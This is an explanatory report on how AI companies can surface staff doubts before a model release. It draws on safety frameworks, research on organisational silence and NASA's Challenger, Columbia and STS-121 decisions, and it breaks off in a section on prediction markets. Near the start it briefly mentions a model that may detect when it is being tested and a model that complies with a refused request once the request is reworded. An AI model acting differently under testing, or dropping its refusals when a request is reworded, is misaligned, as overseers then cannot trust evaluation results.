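# How AI companies find out what their staff privately doubt about a model release

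## Release decisions and why staff keep doubts to themselves

A release decision is an AI company's choice to make a model available, either to the public or for wide use inside the company. Executives base that choice on what their staff tell them, but staff sometimes hold things back. Some of the people who trained or tested the model may believe that it is unsafe, or that the schedule leaves too little time to find out, without telling the executives. Such a belief is a private doubt. Companies have several ways to uncover private doubts, most of them older than the AI industry, including internal betting markets, confidential polls and formal approval by reviewers.

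### From the end of training to the release

When training ends, nobody yet knows everything the new model can do. Staff run evaluations, which are standard tests of ability and behaviour, including tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A red team tries to make the model fail or to misuse it. Other staff draft the system card, which the company publishes with the model to report its tests and the reasons for release. Someone then summarises the results and recommends what to do, and executives decide. The steps themselves are hardly controversial. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and use red teams.

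The last steps follow the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for, what protections they call for and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deploying the model, evaluating it further or strengthening its protections. A model that reaches the first of the framework's two capability thresholds, "High", needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the second, "Critical", also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, provides for outside review and for risk reports, which are periodic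 published assessments of the catastrophic risks from all the company's models. Under an earlier version, staff compiled a report on a new model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, made the final judgement.

So at both companies a few people decide, largely from summaries written by others. Staff can develop doubts at any point before that. A red-teamer may notice on the last afternoon that the model complies with a request it had refused when worded differently, an evaluator may suspect that the model can detect when it is being tested, or an engineer may think a fix needs another two weeks. A team lead then has to pass the concern on, and it has to be included in a written summary and then in a recommendation.

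Messages change on that route. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, a consultancy's summary of research on bad news, describes a 1986 study in which Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility about how they altered what they told their superiors. Some passed on only part of what they had received, while others stressed some points and shortened the rest, held back useful information or changed the content. Employees who trusted their supervisor did less of this. Much of this requires no dishonesty. Suppose a tester writes that the team had no time to try an attack in other languages. The team lead could then truthfully write that testers found no serious failures, without mentioning the untested languages.

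A model may also be dangerous well before the company decides whether to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and drew attention to the risks of developing and testing such models internally. When a doubt surfaces in the final week before a public launch, the model may already have been used internally for months.

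### Doubts about danger and doubts about dates

A doubt about danger and a doubt about the schedule call for different handling, because events treat them differently.

If an employee thinks a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a quiet year after its release doesn't prove the employee wrong, because the employee also thought a quiet year was likely. Checking such an estimate takes many comparable releases, since a 2% chance per release means one catastrophe in fifty releases on average. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is therefore nearly impossible to measure for the doubts that matter most. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that interviewed AI researchers for the US State Department, compared the position to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one pull of the trigger takes it as a reason to pull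 again (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

A company can check doubts about the schedule on a known date. If a tester believes that the safety tests will not be finished by the 14th, the company can record on that day whether the tester was right. But managers can meet a date by cutting the tests, as OpenAI did in 2024 before the launch of GPT-4o. The tester's prediction then turns out to be wrong, even though the worry behind it was sound. A useful question about the schedule therefore has to specify the amount of testing as well as the date.

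### Reluctance, fear and mistaken impressions

People dislike delivering bad news even when nobody could punish them for it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited subjects on the pretext of comparing deodorants. While each subject worked, an experimenter came in and said that someone named Glenn Lester should call home at once about some very good, or very bad, news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing Lester walked in. Of the 36 subjects, 35 told Lester that there was a message. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 82% also told him the news was good when it was, but only 26% told him it was bad when it was, even after he asked whether they knew anything more. The subjects had not caused the news, and their careers did not depend on Lester's goodwill. Rosen and Tesser called this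 reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about unpleasant messages".

Two follow-up experiments bear on the design of a channel for doubts. In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and a colleague had subjects take a message for one of two people who had stepped out of a waiting room. Only half the subjects passed on bad news when the person it concerned came back, but 85% said what kind of news had come when the other person came back. If the same holds in a company, a reviewer with no stake in the launch is more likely to hear doubts than the executive whose launch is at stake. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson later asked subjects to give people their test results. According to The Decision Lab, subjects took longer to give bad results than good ones when they thought the test-taker could see them, but not when they thought they were out of sight. This suggests that they were worried about how they looked,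 which an anonymous channel would ease, although psychologists still disagree about the motive.

Inside an organisation, fear and resignation add to this reluctance. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that strong forces in many organisations lead employees, on a large scale, to withhold information about problems. They describe silence as a group phenomenon, in which employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing, and newcomers learn these beliefs too. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the researchers' summary for a wider audience, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

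For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
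|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| Unsupportive immediate supervisor | 20% |

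Fewer than a quarter of the interviewees mentioned punishment, so a company that only forbids retaliation leaves most of the reasons in the table unaddressed. For example, no policy can stop colleagues from thinking someone is difficult. The numbers deserve some caution because the interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes, and "at least one occasion" includes people who reported only one.

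The remaining cause is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but each supposes that the others hold the opposite. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described this pattern in 1931 after studying students at Syracuse University. In a meeting before a release, every doubter would see calm faces, conclude that the others are confident, and keep a calm face too, which would strengthen the same impression in everyone else. Publishing a tally of private opinions would break the pattern at once.

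It is less clear how common this is in workplaces. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about a time they had kept silent, 26 had some reason to think that co-workers knew of the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. The doubters in those offices knew about each other, but their bosses did not know about the doubts. Showing staff the results of a poll would have told them little, and the results would have helped only if they reached the bosses.

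### Shares, rivals and secrecy

Many employees of AI companies own part of the firm, which adds to these ordinary problems. In December 2025, OpenAI sought a new head of preparedness, offering a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The job includes running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and feeding the results into release decisions. Equity gives its holder a reason to want launches to go ahead on time. It also gives them a reason to fear a disaster that could destroy the company, but the gain from a launch is near and probable, while a disaster is remote. The terms of one job don't show that equity has biased anyone's judgement, but equity makes it harder for outsiders, or the holders themselves, to be sure that it hasn't.

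Competition between AI companies makes objecting to a release look futile. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before that, Fortune (2025) noted, the company had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Whatever the merits of such clauses, an employee who wants to object must now expect the answer that another company will release a similar model anyway. A quarter of the people in the 2003 interviews kept quiet because they thought speaking up would have no effect, and this answer gives employees a reason to think the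 same.

Secrecy can keep staff from learning that colleagues share their doubts. When a company restricts the details of an unreleased model to those who need them, a tester on the biology team may not know what the cybersecurity team has found, and may not be free to ask. Testers who could have combined their tentative worries into a firm objection may never do so. Such restrictions make pluralistic ignorance more likely, in which people with private doubts wrongly assume their colleagues have none, because staff have even less evidence of what others think.

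For its State Department report, Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and some of the employees shared concerns in private. Perrigo describes one who attributed a "lax approach to safety" to the company's wish not to slow down, and another who thought their company's measures for containing a highly capable system were inadequate. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. The report shows that some employees have private doubts, but not how many of the 200 experts shared them. Some of these employees may also have told their managers, since Harris described only a reluctance to go public.

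### How to read a low number of complaints

An executive who has heard few objections may conclude that staff have few. The best-known reason to doubt that conclusion comes from a study of hospital errors. Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, set out to show that better-run nursing units make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety summarises her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, in an article of the same name. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two urban teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, Edmondson sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

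The units' rates of detected errors differed tenfold, from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Unexpectedly, units that rated their nurse manager's coaching higher had more detected errors (rank correlation 0.74), as did units with higher perceived performance (0.76). Adjusting for how ill the patients were did not weaken the result.

Several details suggest that good units admit to more mistakes rather than make more. Errors known only because someone reported them correlated at 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, which did not depend on anyone's candour, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. But the study covered only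 eight units, and a direct question about willingness to report gave a weaker correlation of 0.55, also not significant. Edmondson conceded that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

This work led to the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish a member for speaking up or hold it against them. Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that it is a property of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends heavily on the particular doctors and nurse managers, so wards in the same hospital can differ sharply. An AI company's overall reputation for openness is therefore weak evidence that the team evaluating a particular release will voice its doubts.

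Staff also stay silent on software projects, where the work is closer to that of an AI company. Carrier Management (2014), drawing on 14 studies of status reports, found that many employees put a positive spin on their reports to senior management, mainly because they have less power in the relationship. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) cites the failure of a project called CONFIRM, where several team members knew of serious technical problems but senior management never heard about them.

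Park and Mark Keil, who had studied such failures for years, tested what causes the silence in an experiment later published as *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009). The participants were students with about four years' work experience on average. Each played a software developer who had found a bug that nobody else on the project knew about. Park and Keil wrote eight versions of the story by varying three features of the company: whether it had formal channels for feedback and decentralised decisions, whether the project manager welcomed bad news, and whether top managers resembled the participant in ethnicity, age and gender. Participants then rated how dangerous or pointless it would be to speak up, and how likely they were to report the bug. The analysis covered 250 of them.

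The results are standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relation and numbers further from 0 mean a stronger one. A stronger climate of silence went with less willingness to report (−0.56). The manager's behaviour contributed far more to that climate (0.48) than dissimilar top managers (0.18) or closed structures and missing channels (0.14). On these figures, a new reporting form would accomplish little under a manager who reacts badly to reports. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that participants said what they would do in a story and risked nothing by their answers. Park and Keil assigned the features of the company at random, but the link between the climate and the willingness to report rests on two sets of answers from the same questionnaire.

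Both studies bear on what the executive can infer from the number of complaints, which depends on how many people have doubts and what share of them speak up. Suppose that at one company 40 people doubt a model and one in twenty says so, while at another four people doubt it and half of them say so. Executives at each company hear two complaints, so they can't tell from the count alone which situation they are in. Similarly, if complaints rise after a change of manager, the new manager may have made staff more willing to speak up.

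The share of staff who speak up does not always rise with psychological safety. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery et al., 2025) cites research in radiation oncology in which professions with *lower* psychological safety were more likely than physicians to use the incident reporting system. Perhaps people who feel safe tell a colleague directly, while those who feel unsafe file a report. A low number of formal reports could therefore reflect widespread fear, doubts shared informally, or a sound model.

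### Forecasts, polls and sign-off

A company that can't rely on staff to volunteer their doubts can ask for them. Staff can forecast events such as a missed launch date, either by stating probabilities or by trading in an internal prediction market, where contracts pay out according to what happens and prices can serve as probabilities. The company can also poll staff on whether the model is ready or dangerous. The poll may be confidential, meaning the organisers know who answered but don't tell, or anonymous, meaning nobody can link an answer to a person. The company can also require sign-off, in which a named person or group records approval or refusal before a release. Sign-off may be binding, or executives may be free to overrule it.

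Three tests apply to each of these mechanisms: whether it draws out staff's true beliefs, whether those beliefs are accurate, and whether they change decisions. Evidence on the first is indirect, such as whether answers change when they are anonymous, or whether people say afterwards that they had thought something else. Honest doubts can still be wrong, and a company that delays a release for every one of them will delay many sound models. Forecasts of dates and test results can be compared with outcomes, but forecasts of rare catastrophes mostly cannot. Evidence that the beliefs changed a decision would be a later launch, a longer test or a new safeguard that executives would not otherwise have chosen, not just a record that they read the results.

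A mechanism can bring staff doubts to the people in charge, who may still refuse to act on them. Researchers who study failing software projects call this refusal to act on bad news the deaf effect. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers told managers of their doubts, and the managers overruled them.

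## The space shuttle: overruled engineers, a paper poll and signed dissent

NASA required sign-off for every shuttle launch. About two weeks before a flight, the teams responsible for its parts met for a flight readiness review. Each team reported on its own area, then gave a judgement of "go" or "no-go" (Kohut and Cohen, *Getting to "Yes"*, 2013). Engineers had usually settled the technical problems before the review.

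The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of management approval. Contractors certified their hardware in writing. Project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed it, followed by Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986. Neither that certificate nor the several inches of paper from the later reviews mentioned a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints.

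Staff at lower levels knew the problem well. Since 1982 NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal was seriously damaged in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's flight. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

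### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On 27 January crosswinds stopped a launch attempt, and managers asked everyone responsible whether Challenger could fly the next morning. Nobody raised a concern about the boosters. That afternoon Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned how cold the night in Florida would be. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

Thiokol described its worries about the seals in a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and recommended telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that Thiokol had questions to look into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

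The main call began at about 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that an O-ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, and that cold rubber would move more slowly. He compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence came from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. Hot gas had passed the first seal in both boosters and left jet-black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. When someone objected that a flight launched at 75°F had leaked soot too, Boisjoly answered that it had leaked much less. Asked to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber recovered its shape.

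Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under that rule.

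In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly said that on this call the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund gave the same account, and said he noticed only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out during the hearings that the engineers could not have done this. Five of the joints held on the day, so cold did not always make the seals fail. The engineers were right that cold made a failure more likely, but the managers were asking for proof that the seals would fail.

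At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. The discussion in Utah lasted half an hour and included about ten engineers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without polling the engineers.

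When the call resumed at 11:00, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the discussion, so the NASA managers had not heard the objections and could take the silence for agreement. Boisjoly was listening and still disagreed, but he thought he had already done all he could. The exchange shows the risk of asking a whole meeting for objections after a senior person has announced the answer. If each engineer had been asked in writing, at least two would have opposed the launch.

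The managers above Mulloy and Reinartz heard little or nothing. The two men telephoned Aldrich before midnight about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the matter belonged at his own level and that he considered it resolved. He and Reinartz had told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about Thiokol's concern at about 7 p.m., before the main call. At 5 a.m. they told him it had been resolved in favour of launching. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy Space Center all later told Rogers that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January, and all seven people aboard died.

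### Feynman's paper poll

Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about parts of the shuttle that had not failed. At Marshall he asked to talk to a few engineers about the main engines with no managers present. Managers came anyway, and after two hours the group had covered only 20 pages of a 123-page presentation. Feynman (1987) said in a lecture that he then gave each person a piece of paper and asked them to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines.

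Three engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. The fourth answer came from Lovingood, the manager who had wanted Aldrich told on the night before the launch. Just before the poll, he had assured Feynman that engineers and managers did not differ about the engines. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify the probability, and listed the studies and checks that determined reliability. Feynman told him he had "weaseled" and asked how confident he was. Lovingood said 100 percent, then 100 percent minus epsilon (a tiny amount), and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

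The method probably worked because everyone answered the same narrow question in writing before hearing anyone else's answer. It also required a number, so a manager who could honestly describe a thorough programme of checks still had to say what he thought the checks had achieved. But the poll was tiny and far from anonymous, and engineers who had just watched a shuttle explode may have given gloomier figures than they would have before the accident.

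Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, gives a slightly different figure for Marshall's engineers and adds other people's estimates.

| Who estimated | Probability of engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, in the paper poll | about 1 in 200 |
| Engineers at Marshall, in the appendix | 1 in 300 |
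| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers agreed more with NASA's managers than with Marshall's engineers, so the disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers. It also did not extend to every part of the shuttle program. Feynman found that the engineers and managers working on the flight software communicated well and kept their standards.

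The better-known gap is between estimates of the risk of losing a whole shuttle from any cause. According to Feynman, working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. Part of the evidence for the higher figure came from Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets. He had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a vehicle with people aboard had a probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He noted that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

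The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million, so the record rules out that figure for the whole vehicle. The record is a much weaker test of the figures from the paper poll, because the main engines caused neither loss. Even if the engines had posed a 1 in 200 risk on each flight, NASA would have had about an even chance of completing 135 flights without losing a shuttle to them.

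The poll came too late to affect Challenger. The executive officer of the Commission investigating the accident told Feynman that he would show the other members Feynman's findings, including the poll results, but Feynman later discovered that they had not seen them. He threatened to withdraw his signature from the main report, in part to get his findings published as he had written them.

### Pressure or habit

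The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy's remark about April and Boisjoly's impression that his managers were under great pressure to launch both fit that conclusion. Mason denied that such remarks had made much difference to him. All three testified after the disaster, when each had reason to present his own part favourably.

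The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules. Over several years, each time hot gas damaged a seal, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Their next decision started from that judgement, so damage that would have alarmed the designers gradually became routine. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

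Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy maintained that the flight had broken no launch criterion and needed no waiver. Aldrich found that the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent him the reports an anomaly would have required. Feynman described a similar drift in standards. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through the O-ring's radius. Because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". The seals were not supposed to erode at all, and Feynman compared the claim to finding a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through and calling the bridge three times as strong as it needed to be.

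The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. If pressure caused the decision, NASA should have given it to people with no stake in the schedule and protected those who objected. An anonymous poll would also help, because it lets people state doubts they are afraid to voice. If habit caused it, reviewers who had spent years among the same engineers might have approved the launch even without pressure, and a poll might have recorded sincere confidence. In that case, engineers would need to write down limits before the data arrive, and outsiders would need to ask why the programme has waived a limit six times.

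The result of a poll before the Challenger launch would have depended on whom NASA asked. In a 1985 memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly wrote that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The engineers closest to the seals were worried, but according to the Commission, the project managers at Marshall believed they had ample margin. Averaging everyone's answers could have hidden the concerns of those few engineers.

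### Columbia and the missing photographs

Both explanations also fit the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the physical cause, a piece of insulating foam that fell from the fuel tank and broke open the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002. For the first time, a programme board classed foam loss from there as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly", and managers at the next readiness review accepted with little question that it was safe to fly.

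NASA headquarters had also set 19 February 2004 as the date for completing the core of the International Space Station, which required ten flights in under 16 months, and it distributed a screensaver that counted down to that day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked whether there was undue pressure to meet the date, a question NASA could have put to its own staff in 2002. Some senior managers said definitely not, but the workforce described considerable pressure and a growing worry about safety. The Board judged that the evidence supported the workforce's account.

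The foam broke away from the tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the wing. NASA (2011), in a case study for its own staff, estimated that the largest piece was up to 27 inches (69 cm) long and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next morning, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, but the launch film could not show how badly it had damaged the wing. Engineers asked three times for military or intelligence cameras to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and ended the effort. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers who had asked, wrote a strongly worded email of protest but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump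 the chain of command.

Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. NASA gave its own explanation at a Senate hearing in May 2003, according to a transcript published by SpaceRef: "We had no basis upon which to determine urgency." But the engineers needed the images to find out whether the damage was urgent. As with Challenger, people with doubts had to prove them before anyone would investigate. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, and its seven astronauts died. Gehman said it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. NASA afterwards asked the mapping agency to supply images on every mission, so that engineers would no longer have to argue for them.

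### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. With those powers it could have stopped Mulloy from waiving his own launch constraint, or objected when a programme board downgraded the foam loss of October 2002. NASA gave the role to its chief engineer.

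NASA's project rules also include a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or lodge a formal dissent. If they lodge one, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the points where they differ, and the question goes up a level, if necessary as far as the head of NASA. For the shuttle's last mission in 2011, the agenda in *STS-135 SSP Flight Readiness Review* (Murphy, 2011) lists "Alternate/Dissenting Opinions" shortly before the certificate of readiness.

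### STS-121: two refusals and a launch

In June 2006 NASA's two most senior technical officials refused to approve the launch of STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. On the first, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a part of the fuel tank that NASA then removed. The tank still had 37 small foam ramps that kept ice off metal brackets. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that the heaviest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, against 1.67 pounds for the piece that destroyed Columbia. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. A new ramp design had failed in the wind tunnel. NASA's engineers rated the danger from the ramps "probable/catastrophic", which put it in the unacceptable category. No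 shuttle had flown with a risk formally rated that way.

About 250 people attended the two-day review. At the end Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board members one by one. All were "go" except Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. A combined propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). But the project office responsible for the tank favoured launching, and Gerstenmaier denied that the split was between engineers and managers.

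O'Connor and Scolese recorded their refusals on the certificate of flight readiness. Both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote notes above their signatures. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* quoted the notes. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because the vehicle could be lost, but did not intend to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station. O'Connor also ruled out an appeal, and wrote that he concurred with proceeding, even though he had crossed out the printed statement saying so.

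Their other statements agree with the notes. In a joint statement two days after the review (NASA, 2006), they said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that the crew could return safely. If foam damaged the shuttle beyond repair, the astronauts would wait on the station for Atlantis. O'Connor told reporters that he had also voted no to make sure the decision went to the administrator, Michael Griffin. Harwood quoted him as saying that he had been "no go. Period" and that the risk was "just barely" in the unacceptable range.

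Griffin decided to launch, and explained why at a press conference the same day, recorded in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He thought the launch risked the vehicle and the programme but not the crew. The shuttle had to finish building the station before it retired in 2010, and he would rather accept some of that risk now than have to fit six flights into the final year. If NASA lost another shuttle, he said, he would move to close the programme. He also rejected the idea that a launch needed everyone's agreement. The advisors' role was to advise, he said, and if everyone had to agree, the agency would not need an administrator.

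Griffin's case had weak points. The rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that launching it would be a hard decision. Griffin also doubted the word "probable" because the ramps had caused neither of the two losses in 114 flights. Feynman had attacked this kind of reasoning in 1986, comparing it to Russian roulette. The engineers' rating meant that catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights. If the chance over 100 flights were exactly even, NASA would still have had a 45% chance of flying 114 times without such damage, so the ramps' record was weak evidence against the rating. But Griffin wanted to fly only a few times before replacing the ramps, and on the same assumption the chance of catastrophic damage over three flights would have been about 2%.

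Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely, as both sides had expected.

The two refusals ensured that the person who decided knew of the objection and had to answer it publicly under his own name. They did not delay the launch or, as far as the public record shows, add any safeguard; the rescue plan and the redesign of the ramps were already under way. In 1986 the comparable officials, Moore and Aldrich, had approved a launch without hearing that anyone opposed it. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said that before Columbia people who did not understand why a flight was safe would have kept quiet in the review and complained in the hall. Hale was a manager describing his own agency's reform, but the crossed-out certificates support his account.

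Refusing can also become too easy when officials don't have to appeal the decision to launch. An official who writes "no-go" and lets the launch proceed has some protection if the shuttle is lost, and faces few consequences if it returns. Nothing suggests that O'Connor or Scolese had this in mind, and both defended their positions in public. But if such notes became common, an administrator would struggle to tell a grave warning from a routine one. NASA could have reduced that problem by asking each signatory for a probability as well as a vote. Griffin was disputing whether catastrophic damage was probable over the next 16 flights, while the engineers' rating referred to about 100. Votes of "go" and "no-go" did not show this difference.

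## Prediction markets at Google, Ford and other firms: how well staff bets forecast

Feynman asked each of Marshall's engineers to write down how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Some companies have tried to collect such estimates continuously through internal prediction markets, where staff usually bet play money that the company later converts into prizes.

In his introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (The Journal of Prediction Markets, 2009), the economist Koleman Strumpf set out the usual case for these markets, which is that they let information bypass middle managers who might filter it. If trading is anonymous, front-line staff can bet against a failing project without fear of reprisal, and executives can see the resulting price.

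### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays 1 if a project ships by 30 June and nothing if it doesn't. For someone who thinks the project has a 54% chance of shipping on time, the contract is worth 0.54 on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 0.40 or selling at 0.70. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price tends to settle where traders as a group no longer expect a profit either way. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a sceptical review that the three forecasters wrote for a lending company, therefore treats a price of 0.54 as a 54% probability.

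This reading of the price holds only if people who disagree with the price trade and have enough play money left to move it. People who bet more also have more influence on the price, which improves the forecast if they know more than their colleagues but makes it worse if they are only more confident.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

On an ordinary exchange each buyer needs a seller. With only a few dozen traders, an engineer who wants to bet against a project may find nobody to take the other side. Many companies therefore use software that accepts every bet, at prices set by a formula that the economist Robin Hanson devised, the logarithmic market scoring rule:

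C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the number of shares traders have bought in outcome i, the sum runs over all outcomes, and b is a constant the organisers choose. The software works out C before and after each trade and charges the trader the difference. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum, so the prices of all outcomes add up to 1.

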